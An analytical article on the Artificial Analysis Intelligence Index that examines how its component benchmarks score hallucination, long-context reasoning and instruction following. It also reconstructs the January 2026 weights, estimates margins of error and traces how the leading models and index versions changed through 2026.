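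An automated system built on GPT-5 did most of the question writing. It took facts from official documentation and other reputable publications, turned them into questions, and revised or deleted the weak ones. People only reviewed the results. One draft question asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases could fit, so the system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation had last changed because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than about programming.

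The system also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favor other OpenAI models. Such a bias may exist, but it can't have decided the order, because GPT-5.2 came third among the leaders. Many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows, for example, French employment law.

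During the test, a model has no search engine or documents. It has to reply with just the answer or say that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

### The four grades

A second language model compares each reply with the official answer and gives it one of four grades. At launch this was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives, including GPT-5. One question in the paper concerns the energy content of coal coke, a fuel, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place:

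| Grade | Example reply | Effect on the test's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | +1 |
| Partially correct | "25" | 0 |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model isn't certain without checking a source | 0 |

The full grading instructions are inconsistent about precision. If the official answer is "100 million", "100.2 million" is correct, but if it is "28 million", "28.1 million" is only partially correct. A height of 1.75 metres passes when the official figure is 1.73, although the same instructions require a match to the last significant figure. Giving a version number as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" gets the same grade as inventing one. Such cases are probably a small share of the 6,000 questions, but a model that habitually adds or drops digits could score slightly lower.

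A model neither gains nor loses points for hedging. One example question is about who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy, and the sample reply is that the model doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the reply counts as not attempted.

Each model answers the questions once. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found a standard deviation in the score of below 0.005. That is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale.

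### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the figure for coal coke. If it guesses, it earns 0.1 points on average, and if it admits ignorance it earns nothing. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce one that guesses. Jackson and colleagues take this argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues. Their remedy is to subtract a point for each wrong answer:

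Score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, p is the number of partially correct answers, i is the number of incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions the model declined. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis first called it the Omniscience Index and now calls it the Net Score.

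If a model has a chance q of being right, an answer adds q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, points on average. Guessing raises the score on average only when q is above 50%, and the coal coke guess would lose 0.8 points. The one-point penalty is a choice, and Jackson and colleagues suggest half a point as an alternative. With that penalty, answering would raise the average score whenever the model had more than a one in three chance of being right. For a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good, even a 50% threshold is much too low. The instructions don't mention the size of the penalty, so a model can't work out how sure it needs to be.

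The paper defines two more measures:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. Of the rest, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. With all three measures as percentages, they fit together like this:

Score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy)

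The formula matches the January figures within rounding. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which gives 54 − 0.88 × 46, or 13.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, which gives 43 − 0.58 × 57, or 9.9. VentureBeat reported scores of 13 and 10.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in The Batch, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. By that definition, Gemini would have been right on 54% of the questions and wrong on 88%, which adds up to 142%, and Claude's figures would add up to 101%. Gemini was actually wrong on about 40% of all the questions and Claude on about 33%. These error rates are still high, but Gemini's is less than half of what The Batch's definition implies.

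### GPT-5.2's missing figures

In January, neither VentureBeat nor The Batch gave figures for GPT-5.2. VentureBeat ranked Claude third for accuracy at 43%, behind two Google models, so GPT-5.2 can't have scored higher. In December, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz had listed GPT-5.2's score as −4, compared with +2 for GPT-5.1, and called this "Not a good place to be regressing" in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*.

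By March, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had accuracy and hallucination rates for all three models, precise enough to recover the number of answers behind them:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 3,354 | 2,406 | 240 | 91% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 2,743 | 1,947 | 1,310 | 60% | 13.3 |
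| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 2,628 | 2,688 | 684 | 80% | −1.0 |

GPT-5.2 gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini almost never declined.

The scores for Gemini and Claude are about three points higher than in January, although neither model had changed. Their shares of correct answers grew, mostly replacing partly correct and declined ones, while their shares of wrong answers barely changed. The most likely explanation is the new grading model that Artificial Analysis introduced while version 4.0 was current, which may have been more lenient about the level of detail.

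GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on this test at xhigh reasoning effort, the setting that put it at the top of the index, than at medium. At medium it gave 2,264 correct answers and 2,263 wrong ones, for a score of zero. At xhigh it attempted many more questions, which added 364 correct answers and 425 wrong ones.

Claude, by contrast, gave 299 more correct answers and 734 fewer wrong ones with reasoning switched on than without it, which raised its score from −4 to 13. It seems to have used the extra reasoning partly to identify questions it couldn't answer.

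Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came out in February and scored 33. It gave 39 fewer correct answers than its predecessor and 1,067 fewer wrong ones. By this measure, Google had hardly changed the model's knowledge but had made it far more likely to decline to answer when it didn't know. The small drop in correct answers also suggests that most of the older model's doubtful guesses were wrong.

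### The trouble with the hallucination rate

A model that declined every question would have earned more index points from AA-Omniscience in January than Gemini or Claude did. The test's own score has a milder form of the same problem. Declining everything would score 0, and only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored higher. They acknowledge this but point out that no real model behaved that way. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

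But a model can benefit in the index without declining every question. As of March, Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model, had answered only 52 of the 6,000 questions correctly, but it had declined often enough to keep its hallucination rate at 32%. Version 4.0 gave accuracy and non-hallucination equal weight. Gemma's two figures add up to 68, compared with 65 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 64 for GPT-5.2, so it would have earned more index points from AA-Omniscience than two of the three leaders. Its score on the test itself was −31, which seems much fairer.

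Each model's hallucination rate also covers a different set of questions, the ones it didn't answer correctly. In March, there were 2,646 of these for Gemini and 3,257 for Claude. A more knowledgeable model has fewer such questions, so the same number of mistakes produces a higher rate, and the questions are likely to be harder.

Suppose a new version of Claude correctly answered 600 of the 1,310 questions that the old version had declined or only partly answered, and otherwise replied exactly as before. It would still give 1,947 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 73% because the rate would be calculated over 2,657 questions instead of 3,257. Accuracy would rise by 10 points and non-hallucination would fall by 13.5, so with equal weights the new version would lose about 0.2 index points despite answering more questions correctly.

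Artificial Analysis reduced this problem in June 2026 by making accuracy count twice as much as non-hallucination. With the current weights, the same hypothetical Claude would gain about 0.3 points.

Some published rates are also wrong. The March page gives the reasoning versions of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus the lowest hallucination rates, both 0%. Neither model appears in the data behind the chart, so the zeros are probably missing values. In the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a score of 4.8, the best at the time. Those two figures imply a hallucination rate of about 49%.

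The overall figures can also hide differences between subjects that matter when choosing a model. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and science. Among models with open weights, the larger ones had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. Larger models seem to store more facts, but they don't necessarily get better at detecting when they lack one.

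### Version 1.1 and the autumn leaders

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company filtered out saturated questions, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. Artificial Analysis reported that models scored two points lower on average, but the median difference was only 0.6, so a minority of models must have lost considerably more.

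The company also published a new sample of questions, which it selected to be representative. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, which shows that the sample is representative. The correlation isn't evidence against contamination, because developers hadn't yet had time to train on the new sample.

Claude Opus 5.5 led AA-Omniscience v1.1 with 48 when the test joined the index on 27 October. Soon afterwards, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second, and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

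Google and Anthropic had swapped places since January. Claude Fable 5.1 now had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its accuracy and its score of 46 imply that it answered roughly 22% of all the questions wrongly, and that its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions.

That accuracy is only a few points above Gemini 3 Pro Preview's in January, though v1.1 no longer includes the easiest questions. Wrong answers changed much more, falling from about 40% of the total to under 5%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three, so its accuracy must have been below 50%. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone who can't check the answers would be much safer with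 either of the Gemini models.

### AA-LCR: long documents

AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning) has 100 questions, each with a set of documents totaling about 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words. Unlike in AA-Omniscience, the model is given all the facts it needs and has to find and combine them. A model must be able to take in at least 128,000 tokens at once to get a score.

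The material consists of about 230 documents, totalling about 3 million tokens, and includes company reports, government consultations, legal texts, academic papers and survey reports. The 100 questions use 100,000 tokens each, which adds up to 10 million, so they must share documents. Each document appears in about three questions on average, and a typical question involves seven or eight documents.

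The tasks include comparing financial figures across company reports and following people and companies through a set of legal documents (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a made-up example of the first kind, the model must say which of two retailers increased its operating margin more last year. The first retailer's operating profit rose from $20 million to $30 million and its sales from $200 million to $250 million, so its margin rose from 10% to 12%. The second retailer's margin rose from 15% to 16%, so the answer is the first retailer. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find the eight numbers needed in several hundred pages, some of which may contain similar figures for other years or for a single division.

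The grader's instructions require only that the reply be consistent with the official answer. This standard is loose because a vague reply can be consistent with almost anything. In September 2026, version 1.1 of the test gave the grader clearer instructions.

Version 1.1 also corrected the official answers to 16 of the 100 questions, a high share for a test that the company wrote itself and had used for more than a year. If all 16 had been plainly wrong, a perfect model would have scored 84%. If AA-LCR made up half of the 12.5% of the January index that it shared with IFBench, each question was worth only about 0.06 index points, and the 16 errors would have lowered that model's index score by one point. Its competitors would have lost nearly as much, so the faulty answers can hardly have changed the order of the three leaders.

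The first results, from August 2025, ranged from 14.0% for LG's Exaone 4.0 32B to 69.3% for OpenAI's o3. Models that reason before answering had less of an advantage than on most tests. For example, GPT-4.1 beat DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, without reasoning first. Over the whole test, o3 generated 2.7 million tokens, about 27,000 per question, while Amazon's Nova Premier generated 22,000.

In January, neither VentureBeat nor The Batch gave the three leaders' scores on AA-LCR or IFBench. All three models were newer and generally stronger than o3, so they probably scored around 70% or higher on AA-LCR, but that is a guess.

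By the autumn, the top scores on the test had little room left to rise. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* page lists Kimi K3 first with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. These scores are all consistent with three attempts at each of the 100 questions. If so, the top two differ by one answer out of 300.

Artificial Analysis removed AA-LCR from the index in October. By then the index had another test of long documents, GDP.pdf, from the AI data company Surge AI. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and a reply gets credit only if it meets all of them. The best model in October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, did this in 33% of its attempts. Even a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get about the same score, if the criteria were independent.

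### IFBench: exact instructions

IFBench has 294 prompts, each with at least one requirement that a program can check, such as a word count or format. Its makers chose 58 unusual kinds of requirement so that a model can't do well just from training on common ones.

Take a made-up prompt of this type. The model has to tell staff that the office is closed on Friday, in three sentences, each exactly two words longer than the one before. It might reply:

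"The office closes Friday. Please take your laptop home tonight. We will see you all again Monday morning."

A program splits the reply into sentences and counts four, six and eight words, so the reply passes. Without "all", the last sentence would have had seven words and the reply would have failed, even though no member of staff would have minded.

Models often add a line such as "Here is your note:" at the top, which would spoil the count. Artificial Analysis therefore uses the test's "loose" mode, which also checks versions of the reply without the first line, without the last line and without asterisks, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This is sensible for testing whether a model can satisfy the requirement. But if a business feeds the reply straight into other software, the extra line might cause an error that the loose score would not reveal.

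IFBench doesn't use a language model for grading, so it avoids the doubts about model judges that affect GDPval-AA. But its rules cover only form, so an answer on the wrong topic can pass if its sentences have the right word counts.

Each model attempts every IFBench prompt five times, for a total of 1,470 attempts, so one lucky reply changes the score by less than 0.1 percentage points. Saturation was a bigger problem than chance, and Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from the index in June 2026 because of it, but still runs the test on new models.

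Since then, following exact instructions has counted in the index only as part of larger tasks. In AA-Briefcase, for example, a model has to save each file under the exact name given in the task.

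## Whether the three models were really level

GPT-5.2 would probably have kept its two-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro Preview if the same ten tests had been rerun. It might have lost that lead on a different set of similar tasks, because one heavily weighted test had only 44 tasks. GPT-5.2 stays first or ties for first under a wide range of test weights, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini often swap places.

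### The margin of error

Artificial Analysis puts the 95% confidence interval for the index at less than ±1, according to VentureBeat. The company based this estimate on experiments that tested certain models more than ten times. If a model's true average is 50, at least 95 of 100 runs should give a score between 49 and 51.

A comparison of two models involves two such errors. If they are independent, the margin on the difference is:

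√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

A one-point gap is inside that margin and a two-point gap is just outside it. But ±1 is an upper limit on the interval. If the actual interval were ±0.6, the margin on a difference would be about 0.85, and the one-point gaps would count as real.

Epoch AI draws its error bars differently. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and its bars extend one standard error either side of the average score. That range covers the true average about two times in three. A 95% interval for the same results would be about twice as wide.

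Rounding adds some uncertainty of its own. Scores of 50 and 48 could come from 49.6 and 48.4, or from 50.4 and 47.6.

### How 50 became 51

Reports from the week of the release disagreed about GPT-5.2's score. The Decoder gave it 50 points, while the German magazine Linux-Magazin gave it 51 on 7 January, according to the news aggregator Ground News (2026). Rounding is the likely cause. LLMBase's *Claude 4.1 Opus (Reasoning) vs GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, listed the score as 50.5 on 10 January. An exact score of 50.46, for example, would round to 50, but would become 51 if it were first rounded to 50.5.

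GPT-5.2's index score later rose to 51.3, according to Design for Online's *OpenAI*. The biggest identifiable cause is Terminal-Bench Hard, where its score rose from 44.0% in January to 47.0% in LLMBase's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*. Its scores on the other tests that both pages list are the same.

Artificial Analysis had removed a few faulty terminal tasks. GPT-5.2's scores of 44.0% and 47.0% fit a cut from 47 tasks to 44. With three attempts per task, 62 successes are 44.0% of 141 attempts and 47.0% of 132. The higher score apparently came from excluding nine failed attempts, not from new successes.

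Claude Opus 4.5 gained about as much from the correction as GPT-5.2 did. It scored 44% in November, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article in The Batch, and 47% in April, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)*. The correction therefore barely changed GPT-5.2's lead over Claude. The rest of GPT-5.2's rise probably came from the updated GDPval-AA ratings and the new grading model for AA-Omniscience.

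### A different set of questions

Repeated runs measure how much a model's score varies by chance on a fixed set of questions. A buyer who wants to know how the model will do on other tasks also needs to know how much the score depends on which questions were chosen.

Suppose the 44 terminal tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and that GPT-5.2 either always or never solves a given task. With a score of 47%, the standard error is:

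√(0.47 × 0.53 / 44) ≈ 0.075

The 95% margin is then about ±15 percentage points. Terminal-Bench Hard seems to have made up a sixth of the index, so this test alone adds an uncertainty of ±2.5 index points. Running it a hundred times wouldn't reduce that, because the model would pass and fail the same tasks each time.

Real models solve some tasks only some of the time, which lowers the figure. At the other extreme, if every attempt at every task had a 47% chance of success, the margin would be ±1.4 index points.

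The same calculation for all ten tests, with the always-or-never assumption, gives an interval of about ±2.7 for the whole index. Terminal-Bench Hard accounts for about four fifths of the variance, and the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience add almost nothing.

But this exaggerates the uncertainty of a comparison. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every score, and the difference between two models depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose GPT-5.2 solved six tasks that Gemini failed and Gemini solved four that GPT-5.2 failed. The 95% margin on the difference would be 1.96 × √10 / 44, or about 14 percentage points. That is 2.3 index points, roughly the size of GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini.

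The tasks aren't a random sample, since volunteers wrote them and the developers selected them. So even ±2.7 is only a rough guide to how the scores would carry over to someone else's work.

### Working out the January weights

The version history omits the January weights, but the published scores are enough to recover them. Artificial Analysis also calculates a Coding Index from two tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists Gemini at 46.5 on the index, with 41.7% on Terminal-Bench Hard and 56.1% on SciCode. A plain average of the two tests would be 48.9, but counting Terminal-Bench Hard double gives exactly 46.5. The same rule reproduces the published figures for GPT-5.2 (48.7) and Claude (47.8).

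Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 in June. In that version, the terminal test and SciCode have the same two-to-one ratio, and Humanity's Last Exam counts twice as much as GPQA Diamond or CritPt. The table below applies these ratios to the January categories and assumes that GDPval-AA counted twice as much as τ²-Bench Telecom.

| Measure | Likely weight | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) |
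|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (converted rating) | 16.7% | 48.1 | 45.0 | 35.1 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.3% | 84.8 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.7% | 47.0 | 47.0 | 41.7 |
| SciCode | 8.3% | 52.1 | 49.5 | 56.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 35.4 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 90.8 |
| CritPt | 6.25% | 11.6 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6.25% | 43.8 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
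| AA-Omniscience, 100 minus hallucination rate | 6.25% | 20.3 | 40.2 | 9.1 |
| AA-LCR | 6.25% | 72.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| IFBench | 6.25% | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **51.3** | **49.8** | **48.5** |

The GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience figures are from March, and the GDPval-AA ratings use the conversion formula the company documented later. The Terminal-Bench Hard scores are for the corrected tasks.

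The published totals after that correction were 51.3, 49.7 and 48.4, so the reconstruction is within 0.1 points for all three models. It wouldn't fit if the two agent tests had counted equally, because GPT-5.2 would then have scored 52.8. Other weights could produce similar totals by chance, but the ones used here are very probably close to the real ones. The fit also suggests that the later conversion formula for GDPval-AA was already in use.

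### Who led what

Gemini came third overall but led on four measures, more than either other model. These were SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and factual accuracy. GPT-5.2 led on office work, research physics and following exact instructions. Claude led on customer support, long documents and avoiding false answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude tied on the terminal tasks.

Gemini lost most of its ground in two places. It fell 2.2 index points behind GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, which tests office work and is one of the two most heavily weighted tests, and 1.9 points behind Claude because it tended to guess. Neither of the other two models lost as many points to a single weakness as Gemini did on office work.

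GPT-5.2's lead over Claude, about 1.5 index points, depends heavily on IFBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 75.4% and Claude scored 58.0%. That difference is worth 1.1 points. If Artificial Analysis had left IFBench out and given its weight to AA-LCR, GPT-5.2 would have been 0.4 points ahead. IFBench was saturated by June, but in January it separated these two models better than most of the other tests did.

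Claude trailed both other models on the December Coding Index. It overtook Gemini under the January weights because the index no longer included LiveCodeBench and counted the terminal test double.

### Changing the weights

The next table shows the totals with different weights. When a category is left out, the other three share its weight equally. When a category counts double, it makes up 40% of the total and each of the others makes up 20%.

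| Weights | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| January weights | 51.3 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
| All ten tests equal | 54.9 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| AA-Omniscience scored on accuracy alone | 52.8 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Without Agents | 48.3 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Agents doubled | 53.1 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Without Coding | 52.2 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
| Coding doubled | 50.8 | 49.4 | 48.1 |
| Without Scientific Reasoning | 54.0 | 54.0 | 50.1 |
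| Scientific Reasoning doubled | 49.7 | 47.2 | 47.5 |
| Without General | 50.7 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| General doubled | 51.7 | 50.7 | 49.1 |

GPT-5.2 is first in every row except the one that excludes the science tests, where Claude ties with it. It didn't lead on most of the tests, but it ranks first because it was rarely far behind. Its only really poor result was its hallucination rate, and Gemini's was worse.

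Second place is much less secure. Gemini overtakes Claude in four of the ten alternatives, including the simplest, which weights all ten tests equally. Readers who took The Batch's description of the index, "an average of 10 benchmarks", to mean a plain average would have expected Gemini to be second. Scoring AA-Omniscience on accuracy alone has a larger effect, moving Gemini from 1.3 points behind Claude to 1.3 points ahead, although that test makes up only an eighth of the index.

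Artificial Analysis itself changed the category weights in June, to 34% for Agents, 24% each for Coding and Scientific Reasoning, and 18% for General. Applying these weights to the January tests gives totals of 52.1, 50.5 and 48.7, in the same order as before.

The weights within a category can also change which model leads. GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 60.3 to 59.8 in the Agents category as reconstructed here. But Artificial Analysis also publishes an Agentic Index, where Claude scores 68.2, according to Design for Online's *Anthropic*, and GPT-5.2 scores 65.9. A plain average of the two agent tests would also put Claude ahead, by 67.3 to 66.5, so the Agentic Index probably gives customer support more weight than the main index does.

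### Effort and cost

The reasoning setting affected scores far more than the choice among these three models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 33.6, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)*, almost 18 points below its score at xhigh. Its results fell especially steeply in customer support, from 84.8% to 46.5%, and on long documents, from 72.7% to 38%. On SciCode, which supplies the scientific background in the prompt, its score fell only from 52.1% to 40.4%.

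Claude, too, was near the top only with its reasoning mode on. On version 3.0 of the index, it scored 70 with reasoning and 60 without.

The top settings weren't equally expensive. These are the reported costs of running the full set of tests for each version:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | $1,294 | $2,322 | +79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | $1,498 | $1,510 | +1% |
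| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | $1,201 | $988 | −18% |

In December the three models cost fairly similar amounts to test, and Claude cost the most. A month later GPT-5.2 cost more than twice as much to test as Gemini. Prices can't explain this, since GPT-5.2's cost rose and Gemini's fell when the tests changed. GPT-5.2 at xhigh probably did much more work on the new tests, which included long office tasks and research physics.

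GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 cost roughly $5 and $25, about a third as much as its predecessor. GPT-5.2 was cheaper per token, but its total bill was 54% higher, so it must have processed far more text.

When Claude came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it used significantly fewer tokens than nearly all other reasoning models. It generated about 29 million output tokens over the full set of tests, according to the comparison with its successor in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

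So the three-way tie was between models that cost very different amounts to run. GPT-5.2 at medium effort had scored 67 on version 3.0, six points below Gemini and three below Claude. Its medium-effort score on version 4.0 would be a better basis for comparing the models at similar cost, and might well have put GPT-5.2 third.

High effort also takes more time. In the January data on LLMBase, GPT-5.2 at xhigh took 42 seconds to begin its answer. That wait is acceptable for a report that would take a person all day, but not for a customer on a support line.

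This doesn't make the published ranking unfair, because Artificial Analysis set out to compare the strongest versions on offer, and customers could buy GPT-5.2 at xhigh. But GPT-5.2 scored only two points higher than Gemini and cost $1,334 more to test, and many buyers would have preferred the lower cost to the extra points.

### Other rankings that winter

Different models led rankings that measured other things. Gemini 3 was first on much of LMArena, and Claude Opus 4.5 beat the other two models on SWE-Bench Verified.

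GPT-5.2 stood out on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers don't help. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort solved 52.9% of the puzzles with two attempts allowed at each, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1 at high effort. On version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.2 led GPT-5.1 by only three points, 73 to 70. That version had no test of this kind of reasoning, and several of its tests were almost saturated.

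On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%, against 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 87.5% for a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Neither of the last two versions was in the three-way tie. Claude cost $1.47 per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro $11.65, and Deep Think an estimated $44.26.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest equivalent to the Intelligence Index, since it also combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI publishes an interval for each model's score, and the intervals are wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model from September 2025, scores 146.9, with an interval of 144.2 to 152.6. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scores 156.2, with an interval of 153.7 to 163.8.

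Epoch AI calculates that the best score on that scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the two intervals span seven to nine months of frontier progress. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out within about a month of each other, so they would have been hard to rank even with a careful composite that included more benchmarks.

### Convergence or cancellation

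There is fairly good evidence that the leading companies had really converged. Months before the tie, Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) reported "no signs of consolidation or clear winners" and listed xAI among the leaders with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The three models stayed within three points of each other when Artificial Analysis later replaced three of the ten tests, although their order changed. GLM-4.7, the best open-weights model, was six points behind Gemini, a larger gap than variation between repeated runs or the choice of questions would easily explain.

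The three models also scored within five points of each other on the GPQA Diamond, customer support and long-document tests. It is reasonable to call them level on those tests, though GPQA Diamond was nearly saturated.

The gaps were larger on the other tests. Across the eleven measures, the median gap between the best and worst of the three models was seven percentage points. Their total scores were less than three points apart because no model led on every measure. GPT-5.2 scored about 50 with even results, while Claude reached a similar score with weak science results and relatively cautious answers.

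By Artificial Analysis' margin of error, TokenRing's phrase "statistical tie" is therefore right for first and second place and for second and third, but doubtful for first and third. Even if the scores were tied, the phrase is misleading as advice to a buyer. In January, a business that needed thousands of product descriptions in an exact format had good reason to choose GPT-5.2 over Claude. For factual questions whose answers nobody would check, there was good reason to prefer Claude to both of the others, although even Claude was often wrong.

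## How the lead changed after January, and how later versions rescored the models

GPT-5.2 held first place for about a month. By mid-June the lead had passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four times, and the best score on the version 4.0 tests had risen from 50 to nearly 65. Artificial Analysis then began to revise the index, and scores fell. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 13 points in six days although the model hadn't changed.

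### The leaders on version 4.0

| Date (2026) | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | 50, later 51 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 |
| March | GPT-5.4, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 60 |
| End of May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| 10 June | Claude Fable 5 | Nearly 65 |

The last score follows from GPT-5.5's score of 60 and a headline in which Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model.

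The three-way tie was over by February, when the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were six points apart. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article in The Batch, also reports that testing cost $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2. In January the highest-scoring model had also been the most expensive of the three to test, but Gemini, the new leader, cost less than 40% as much as either rival.

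This is hard to reconcile with the "frontier plateau" that TokenRing announced on 8 January. The top score rose by seven points in the next two months and by 11 before the end of May. Artificial Analysis made small corrections to the tests and grading during that time, but these added only about one point to GPT-5.2's score.

Some of the progress was in behaviour rather than knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about nine points more than Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It declined more questions, which cut its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience from 91% to 50%. At the likely January weight of 6.25%, that added 2.6 index points, more than a quarter of the gain. Its score on the CritPt physics problems roughly doubled, to about 18%, but that added only 0.6 points. Better office work probably accounted for about 1.7 of GPT-5.4's six extra points, since its March GDPval-AA rating was 205 points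 above GPT-5.2's.

Models with open weights were improving about as fast. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 became the first of them to reach 50, eight points more than GLM-4.7 had scored in January. GPT-5.2 had topped the index with the same score at the start of the year. Testing GLM-5 cost $547, about a quarter of the cost of testing GPT-5.2.

### Eight revisions in six months

| Version | Date (2026) | Main reason | Leader |
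|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | More weight on agents; harder tests in place of saturated ones | Claude Fable 5 (60) |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Better models to grade answers | Claude Opus 5 (63) |
| 4.2 | 4 September | More realistic tasks and more private tests | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Harder terminal tasks, broader office automation | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) |
| 4.3.1 | September | Newer models as judges | – |
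| 4.3.2 | September | New method for calculating Elo ratings | Claude Opus 5.5 (58, in October) |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Private tests in the majority | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| 5.0.1 | November | More robust grading of CritPt | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) |

Version 4.1 raised the Agents category from 25% of the index to 34% and made GDPval-AA the heaviest single test, at 20%. Claude Fable 5 came first but was unavailable at the time, so Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points, was the best model customers could use. Artificial Analysis also began to publish the average cost per task. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 and GPT-5.5, one point behind, cost $0.99. The Chinese open-weights model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and cost $0.04.

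Artificial Analysis (2026) presented version 4.1.1 as a minor update. It changed the models that grade three of the tests and fixed grading errors in τ³-Banking, the customer-support test, that occurred when an agent ran into trouble and then recovered. Most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, more than the gap between first and third place in January. Even a minor update can therefore reorder models with close scores.

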